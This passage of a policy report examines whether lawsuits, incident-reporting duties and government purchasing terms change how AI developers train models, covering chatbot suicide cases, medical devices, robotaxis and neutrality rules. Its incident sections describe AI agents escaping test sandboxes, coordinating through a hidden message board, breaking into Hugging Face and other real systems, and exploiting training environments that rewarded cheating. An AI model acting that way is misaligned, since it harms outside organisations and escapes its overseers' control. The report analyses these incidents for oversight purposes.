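Accident records provide a more direct measure of safety. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied a 1994 law that ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft at least 18 years old. Aircraft became less likely to crash after reaching that age, apparently because owners took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. The study provides little evidence about how manufacturers design new aircraft. Its findings also may not apply to chatbots, because a distressed teenager has far less control over a chatbot's risks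 than a pilot has over a plane's.

These studies give stronger evidence that liability can make products scarcer than that it makes them safer. Moderate liability seems to increase research on products, but a large and sudden risk of liability can drive suppliers away. The companies studied could also buy insurance against well-understood accidents, and AI developers may not be in that position.

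### What Character.AI changed

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The company immediately announced changes to its models for minors and messages directing users to a suicide hotline. In December, days after two families in Texas sued, the company described a separate model for teenagers, with stricter limits on romantic content and filters on both users' messages and the model's replies. It introduced reports for parents in March 2025.

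Character.AI's separate model probably involved some post-training, but the company published too little for outsiders to tell how much. In November 2025, after a year of trying to make open-ended conversations safer for under-18s, it stopped letting them have those conversations.

By then the company faced pressure from regulators and lawmakers as well as lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that the FTC had opened an inquiry into how chatbot makers protect children, and that state attorneys general had sent technology companies a warning letter. California had also passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. The ban on teenagers' conversations could have been a response to any of these pressures.

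### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI started some of its work before the Raine family sued. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), the company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. It introduced reminders to take breaks and was already working with more than 90 doctors on how to judge ChatGPT's responses.

The family sued on 26 August. The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company said it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had changed its mind. It acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations, so ChatGPT might recommend a hotline at first and give a harmful answer many messages later. It also promised parental controls and an update to GPT-5.

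A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out plans for the next 120 days and said the work was "already underway". In late September the company began testing a router that moved sensitive conversations to a different model. It also released parental controls that month, and on 3 October it deployed the updated GPT-5, 38 days after the Raine suit.

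Seven more cases followed in November, and Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) describes them from the plaintiffs' side. In May 2026, OpenAI returned to the problem of long conversations in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It had changed the model's training so that ChatGPT would notice warning signs that build up gradually, and had added "safety summaries", short notes that carry those signs from one conversation to another.

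| Change | Level of response | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders, August 2025 | Product feature | Planned work, since they came before the Raine suit |
| Parental controls, September 2025 | Account settings | Work begun earlier that year, and the FTC inquiry |
| Routing of sensitive conversations, September 2025 | Choice of model, with no change in weights | OpenAI had already built the router for other uses |
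| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | Post-training | Earlier work with doctors, and press reports of delusions |
| Age prediction, January 2026 | Separate model that sorts accounts | State laws, and pressure from regulators |
| Training on context, May 2026 | Post-training | Longer-running research on safety |
| Safety summaries, May 2026 | Stored notes outside the weights | The same research |

### How much the October update changed

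OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the clearest evidence of a change in the model. It compares the default model of 15 August with the one deployed on 3 October, scoring each by the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Test | August model (%) | October model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7 | 97.6 |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3 | 92.6 |
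| Users who intend to harm themselves | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |

The largest gains were on the two new tests, which OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly. Choosing such cases makes the old model look worse than it would on ordinary conversations. OpenAI also wrote the rules and graded the answers with another AI model, so some of the improvement could come from training the new model to do well on these particular tests.

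OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) adds ratings by psychiatrists and psychologists. They found 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers about severe mental illness than with GPT-4o, 52 per cent fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42 per cent fewer about emotional reliance. These improvements are substantial but smaller than those in the first two rows of the table. On the test of delusions, psychosis and mania, failures fell by about 90 per cent, even though the baseline was a newer model than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

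OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory responses in real use fell by 65 per cent for both mental illness and self-harm, and by about 80 per cent for emotional reliance. The self-harm estimate includes the effect of extra safeguards as well as the new model. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even rare failures could affect many people.

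After the May 2026 changes, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50 per cent in its own difficult tests. It didn't publish the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 40 to 60 per cent, for example, or from 60 to 90 per cent.

### Did the lawsuits cause the training?

OpenAI's response went beyond warnings and age checks to include changes to post-training. The timing suggests that the Raine suit led OpenAI to publish its plans earlier, and the suit may well have sped up the work. But OpenAI had described the work three weeks before the suit, so the suit can't have prompted it.

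The threat of lawsuits may still have influenced that earlier work. Garcia sued Character.AI ten months before Raine's parents sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a judge let Garcia's case proceed. OpenAI therefore had good reason to know, before the Raine suit, that it could be sued too. Comparing dates around the Raine suit would miss any such influence.

Press coverage could have had much of the same effect without a lawsuit. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), Galasso and Luo found that after widespread reports of radiation overdoses from CT scanners, companies developed more technology to limit the dose. Before the Raine case, newspapers had already reported on people whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged, and each new lawsuit brought more coverage. This makes it very difficult to separate the effect of developers' fear of damages from the effect of their fear of bad press.

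In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o after people objected to it. But many users also protested when the company later began routing sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledging "the strong reactions". If OpenAI had cared only about keeping those users happy, it would probably have let GPT-4o keep handling those conversations, so either some other pressure or the company's own concern for safety must have mattered more.

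Google may be a counterexample. It was a defendant in Garcia's case, yet EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit alleging that Google knowingly rushed out its most dangerous Gemini model in December 2025 to catch up with competitors. The suit concerns a 13-year-old girl whom Gemini allegedly helped to plan her suicide. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, Google put catching up with competitors ahead of the legal risk, even after more than a year of litigation.

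### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have not settled whether strict product liability applies to chatbots. Character.AI argued that its app was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Judge Anne Conway let the claims proceed in May 2025. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, read her decision as treating the app as a product when the alleged defect is in its design, but not when it is in ideas or expression. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reads the decision as leaving the question open.

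That distinction matters for training. A missing age check is plainly part of an app's design, but a model's habit of agreeing with delusions results from training choices and reaches the user as words. If courts count that habit as expression, strict liability will encourage age checks and parental controls more than better post-training. Conway also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain, 2025) reports that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech.

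No higher court reviewed the decision. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in October 2026, in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product.

California may produce the next important rulings. A San Francisco judge is handling the ChatGPT cases, which numbered twelve when the court coordinated them in February, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Families could win even without a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. In March, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, though the court had refused to extend product liability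 to them, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for allegedly making unfounded promises of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A company can reduce the risk of such a suit by training a safer model, but also by promising less.

A court can protect someone with a narrow order that doesn't require any change to the model. In April, a California judge required OpenAI to keep one man's account locked after his former girlfriend said ChatGPT was fuelling his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

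### Europe's new liability law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still debating whether it is one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Companies are strictly liable for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and they can't exclude that liability in their terms of use.

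The directive also makes defects and causes easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include training records, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult for a family, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the family shows is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. In the earlier example, such rules would move the developer from paying for a quarter of injuries towards paying for all of them, the level at which post-training was worthwhile.

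Developers keep some defences. A company can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. This defence might protect a developer whose model behaved in a way that no known test could have revealed. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so some developers who publish weights will face no claim under it.

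A company normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after it released the product. But it can't use that defence if the product remained under its control and the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of one needed for safety. Suppose a developer learns six months after release that its chatbot gives dangerous advice late in long conversations. It can retrain the model or add a filter. If it does nothing, it may have to pay for the injuries that follow.

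## Do incident reports lead to changes in design and training? Evidence from medical devices and automated cars

Europe's new liability law may hold a company liable if it learns of a danger in its chatbot and does nothing. Lawmakers require incident reports partly to reveal such dangers sooner and get companies to fix the designs that cause them.

Suppose a chatbot tells a child what dose of a medicine to take. For a reporting duty to make the next model safer, five things have to happen:

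1. Somebody detects the failure, such as a parent who reads the conversation.
2. The company reports it to a regulator.
3. Engineers find the cause, perhaps a lack of long conversations in the training examples.
4. The company changes the design, by retraining the model or adding a filter.
5. Somebody checks that the failure has become rarer.

The process often ends at the first step because people don't notice a failure or don't recognise it as one. Companies may also decide that an incident is too minor to report, stop investigating at the first cause they find, or close the case as soon as they release a fix.

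### How American regulators follow a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by risk. The maker of a high-risk device, such as a heart valve, usually has to show in clinical trials that the device is safe and effective. Most medium-risk devices go through an easier process called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Nearly all AI devices have gone through this process, including programs that look for signs of a stroke on brain scans.

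Once a device is on sale, its maker has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. Urgent cases have a deadline of five working days. Makers usually recall dangerous devices voluntarily, but the FDA can order them to. A recall may involve only a repair, a new label or a software update.

*Medical Devices* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, found that fewer than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. In 1990, Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices.

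Some reports also arrive late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4 million reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed 71 per cent of them within 30 days, and three companies accounted for more than half of the late reports.

The system works even less well for AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the FDA's database was inadequate for judging their safety. A nurse can see that a pump has stopped, but if a program starts to miss slightly more tumours because a hospital has bought a new scanner, there may be no single event to report.

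### Did the reports change later devices?

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein, are probably the best example of reports changing later designs. The FDA received about 56,000 reports on them from 2005 to 2009, and makers carried out 87 recalls. Many of the problems came from software or confusing controls. On some pumps, one press of a key could register as several, so a dose of 5 might become 55. In 2010 the FDA began asking makers for more evidence of safe design before clearing a new pump. It also ordered Baxter to recall and destroy about 200,000 pumps that the company had spent years trying to fix.

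Elsewhere, dangerous designs seem to have carried over to new products. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 510(k) devices that had had the most serious class of recall. Makers had won clearance for 44 per cent of these devices by comparing them to an earlier device that had also had such a recall. New devices based on a recalled one were more than six times as likely to have a serious recall themselves. Some kinds of device are harder to make safe, which may explain part of this difference.

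A developer could repeat this mistake with a chatbot by adding a filter after a report and then training the next model on the same flawed examples.

### Permission to retrain in advance

The maker of an AI device normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This gives it a reason not to retrain the device when it collects better data. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave a legal basis to "predetermined change control plans". A maker describes its future changes when it first applies, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry them out without applying again. The FDA's guidance asks for three things:

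- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests that the new version must pass and the way the maker will release it
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

In an early example, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance with a plan of this kind in February 2020. The software guides users in moving an ultrasound probe to get a clear picture of the heart. In a study of 240 patients, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to take pictures, from which cardiologists could judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber in 98.8 per cent of cases. A retrained version can be tested in a similar way.

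These plans are still uncommon. The FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI devices by mid-2025, and probably only a few dozen of them had such a plan, partly because the agency had authorised many of the others before the 2022 law.

The plan is a deployment rule that applies directly to training, because the maker must decide before release how it will choose new data and what a retrained model must achieve. But the plan permits retraining without requiring it, so a maker that receives worrying reports can leave its model unchanged unless the FDA or the threat of a lawsuit pushes it to act.

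A regulator could ask for a similar plan for the rule on dosage advice, with tests that each new version of a chatbot must pass. A plan for everything a general-purpose model does would be much harder to write, because a new base model may change thousands of behaviours that nobody thought to list, whereas Caption Guidance performs only one task.

### Crash reports and the Cruise recall

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. At first, they had one day to report a serious crash. A 2025 amendment gave them five days and exempted some less serious crashes from reporting.

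The order helps with detection, but crash counts are hard to compare between companies. A company whose cars automatically send it data will learn about crashes that another company misses, so it may look more dangerous only because it knows about more of its crashes.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month.

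In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and updated the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. A company could make such a change by adding a rule in ordinary code, without retraining a model. Cruise had already lost its permits by then, so the reporting order was only part of the reason for the change. In 2024, Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty for filing incomplete reports.

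Cruise estimated that a crash of this kind might cause serious injury only once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, so nobody learned much about whether the fix worked.

In late 2025, cars from Waymo, another robotaxi company, kept passing stopped school buses in Austin. The standing order was unlikely to catch this problem because the cars hit nobody and there was no crash to report. But the buses carried cameras, and the school district counted about 20 cases, several of them after Waymo had told the district that it had updated the software. The district could check that first fix only because it had its own records. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that December.

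### What AI developers have to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. They have two days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

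California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", and less if people are in imminent danger. The report must include the date and nature of the incident, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Unlike in Europe, developers don't have to describe a fix. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny.

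California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers tampering with weights, theft of weights and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but other developers may not hear about a danger they share.

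### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using "sandboxes", isolated computers meant to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out through flaws in a shared software service, which they also used as a message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

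OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 5 July, OpenAI's security team responded to an outage that the agents had caused, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board. They closed one security hole, had the service rebuilt and let the tests resume. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

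OpenAI already had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to training. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this. The test also contributed, because some of its tasks may have had no honest solution and the agents rarely gave up. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

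By 26 August OpenAI had reported several changes. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks according to Fortune (2026), and its largest planned run was still on hold. It was expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and building exercises that train models to distrust unauthorised instructions. In addition to these changes to training, it added stronger sandboxes, limited internet access and monitored more of its training and testing.

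One of OpenAI's measurements shows why a company might change only what surrounds a model, such as its software and system prompt. In this test, running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, with no change to the weights. OpenAI gave no similar figure for the new training, so outsiders can't yet tell how much safer it made the models.

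### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these break-ins within two days of starting the review. By publication, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed.

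The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open because of a misunderstanding. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Another model stopped when it realised that its target was real.

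In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. If it had stopped there, closing the connection would have looked like a sufficient fix. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation and reported that Mythos 5 still attacked, which is good evidence that the fault lay partly in the model.

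Anthropic responded by adding software that blocks escape attempts in real time and setting stricter rules for outside testers. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added similar monitoring to them, designed so that models wouldn't learn to evade it.

Anthropic's largest reported overhaul of training began in April, so the July disclosures can't have caused it. The company froze changes to its training environments for about a month after finding that many rewarded cheating or contained tasks that didn't work. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments and put them back only once someone had fixed them. To test whether such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the company's released models behaved much better.

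| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First sign or breach | Late May: a team saw agents online | April: first break-in |
| Company identified the breach | 20 July | 23–24 July |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |
| Change in training | Pause, new graders and new exercises | Pause of riskier environments, with the main overhaul done earlier |
| Change in access | Stronger sandboxes and less internet access | Stronger sandboxes and rules for outside testers |
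| Change in monitoring | Wider checks on models' reasoning | Real-time blocking and wider checks |

OpenAI therefore made its disclosure about eight weeks after the first sign, but only a day after it connected its agents to the break-in. Anthropic made its own about three months after the first break-in and a week after it started its review. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 required either company to tell the public. Hugging Face had already announced that someone had hacked it, which would have made silence risky for OpenAI.

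Public disclosure seems to have had more effect here than the reporting duties. Anthropic might not have found its own incidents for months if OpenAI had sent only a confidential report to a regulator.

### Deciding which incidents count

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but might not cover future incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a model that OpenAI never released carried out most of the break-in, and Europe's rules may not apply to such a model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which probably strengthened the case for reporting.

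Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this.

In a third incident, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it, but the Commission confirmed receiving a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A spokesperson wouldn't say when the report arrived, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed it before or after the story came out.

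In California, an official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Hundreds of agents had broken into another company, but nobody was hurt. Later that month, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

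### The Commission asks what changed

The European Commission first used its new enforcement powers in August, when it asked leading developers about safety, security and copyright. In October it disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

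By November, the Commission was asking about the last steps of the feedback process. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a request for the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These questions came too late to have caused the changes both companies announced in August, though the companies knew by then that the Commission could fine them. The answers could be useful if officials check them. A list of new training exercises shows that a company did some work, but a better test would be to run the old and new models through the same impossible tasks, without the usual filters, and count how often each tries to break out.

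In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether it can act, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. If it can, it could require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a company to withdraw a model from the market (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Withdrawal would not have affected the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had never put it on the market.

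## Can a government buyer's terms change a model's values?

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and as buyers they can ask for things they might fail to pass into law. Since July 2025 the US government has wanted the language models it buys to be truthful and politically neutral. In early 2026 its Defense Department told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic refused.

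### How buying differs from making law

Purchase terms bind only companies that want to sell to the government, so a developer that dislikes them can give up that business and keep serving other customers. A president can usually change the terms without a vote in Congress, though the next president can drop them just as quickly. The government also has more freedom to influence speech when it buys than when it regulates. Even the groups that attacked the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy accepted this.

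How much the terms matter depends partly on how much the government spends, and direct sales can be tiny. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. Companies presumably charge so little because a government customer brings prestige and may lead to bigger contracts.

The developer in the earlier cost example would lose $90 million by changing its one global model. If the government pays it $50 million a year, it would rather lose that customer than change the model. If it would also lose the government's contractors, who spend another $500 million, the change is worth making. But in both cases the developer would prefer to offer a separate government version with its own system prompt, which might cost only $2 million.

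### What the order and the memo require

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. One of its complaints is about a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the White House budget office, and the document is also known as memo M-26-04. It repeats the order's two principles:

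- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that don't slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

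The exception at the end of the second principle gives developers an easy way to comply. The order told the budget office to let companies meet the neutrality principle by disclosing information such as a model's system prompt, specification and test results. A developer could therefore leave the model's leanings unchanged and describe them.

| When | What the agency asks the seller for |
|---|---|
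| Every purchase | A policy on acceptable use, a model, system or data card, guides for users, and a way to report biased answers |
| If the agency wants more | What the developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects accuracy, system prompts, what the filters block, and the results of bias tests |
| If the agency wants more | Any training done abroad, and any changes made to comply with a government other than the federal one |

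Large developers already publish most of what the first row lists, and a general inbox is enough to receive the reports. An agency could learn a good deal about training from the information in the second and third rows, including whether a developer had adjusted its model for Colorado or for China's content rules. But agencies may ask for this information only if it bears directly on the two principles.

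Agencies should also avoid demanding a model's weights or other sensitive technical data "where practicable". This is advice, not a ban, but without the weights an agency may be unable to tell whether a neutral answer comes from training or a filter.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vought told them to make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so they could terminate a contract for default if the seller refused to correct a breach. Under the order, the seller then pays for removing the model. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

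### One department's contract clause

The Energy Department issued its instructions on 8 May 2026, eight weeks after the deadline. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a clause for contracts in which AI is a main part of what the department is buying. It works roughly like this:

1. The contractor tests the model for political and other bias, using sets of questions that the government has approved. Where feasible, these include pairs of prompts that approach a subject from opposite sides.
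2. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense by adjusting the model or its configuration. For repeated inaccuracies, the fix may include "additional training or tuning".
3. The contractor gives written notice before making material changes to training data, model architecture, safety policies or filters that are likely to affect the answers.
4. It checks every year that the model still complies.
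5. If it doesn't correct a breach in time, the department can withhold payment, stop using parts of the system or pursue termination.

The order forbids developers to build in partisan judgments intentionally. The clause is stricter on this point because it covers any model that systematically favours a party, ideology or viewpoint by default, even if nobody intended it. It also applies to subcontractors at every level, so a company that builds an application for the department may have to pass the terms on to the model's developer.

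The clause still gives developers little reason to retrain. A contractor can offer a new system prompt as its fix, and it tests its own model on questions it knows in advance. It also sets no pass mark for neutrality. The clause leaves out the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, because the department found the rule too complex to apply to research for now.

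### What the developers measured

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the months after the order. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded each answer for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as its own or covering only one side. GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. However, most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure would be low even for a fairly biased model.

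Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) tested models for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask why the Democrats' approach to healthcare is better, and the other why the Republicans' is. A model loses marks if it writes three careful paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, which is a reason for caution about small differences.

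Neither company credited the order, and it can't explain much of these results. Trump signed it 13 days before Anthropic released Opus 4.1 and 15 days before OpenAI released GPT-5, so both companies must have already done nearly all of the training. Anthropic has trained character traits into its models since Claude 3 in early 2024. By late 2025, the traits it rewarded included answering so that readers couldn't identify the model as liberal or conservative.

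Broader political pressure is harder to rule out. In February 2025, OpenAI strengthened the guidance on objectivity in its Model Spec, and in April Meta announced that it had worked to reduce a leftward lean in Llama 4. Both came after Trump's election and before the order. The companies could have been anticipating what the new administration wanted or responding to customers who disliked being lectured.

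The order may have influenced what companies publish more than how they train. Even with publishing, a company could have influenced the government instead, since Anthropic published a test that used pairs of political prompts four weeks before Vought's memo gave such pairs as an example of a suitable test.

*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) provides an independent baseline from before the order. About 10,000 Americans judged 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, and on 18 of the questions they saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Repeating the study with 2026 models would be a good way to test whether the order had an effect, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

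### Can a developer train for neutrality?

A developer can train for something close to it. Even-handedness between two mirrored requests is defined clearly enough for a grader to score it thousands of times during post-training. When Anthropic checked its grading, other AI models agreed with the main grader on more than 90 per cent of the answers, while human graders agreed with each other on about 85 per cent. Changing a model's leanings may also take little training. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) moved a model's results on political questionnaires to the left or right with a modest amount of fine-tuning. Westwood and colleagues found that instructing models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, which suggests that a buyer could get some of what it wants without any training.

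*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues, as do critics of the FTC's proposal, that no model can be truly neutral. It recommends approximations, such as presenting several reasonable views or stating a bias openly. The results for Llama 4 support part of this argument. Meta reported that the model had become much more balanced, but it then came last by a wide margin in Anthropic's test. Both companies could be right, since they measured different things.

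The two principles can also conflict. Suppose an Energy Department employee asks a model whether burning fossil fuels is the main cause of recent warming. A truthful model answers yes, and so disfavours the opposing viewpoint. The department's clause requires truth-seeking but also forbids systematically disfavouring any viewpoint, without specifying which requirement comes first. The order adds to the problem by listing "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with a destructive ideology, though researchers study both as questions of fact. A cautious developer might train its model to avoid those subjects, which would make the model less truthful without making it neutral.

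Neutrality therefore seems specific enough to train for when a question is about values and each side has a reasonable case. On disputed facts, a developer has to guess how the official who reads the answer will judge it.

### The complaint about Grok

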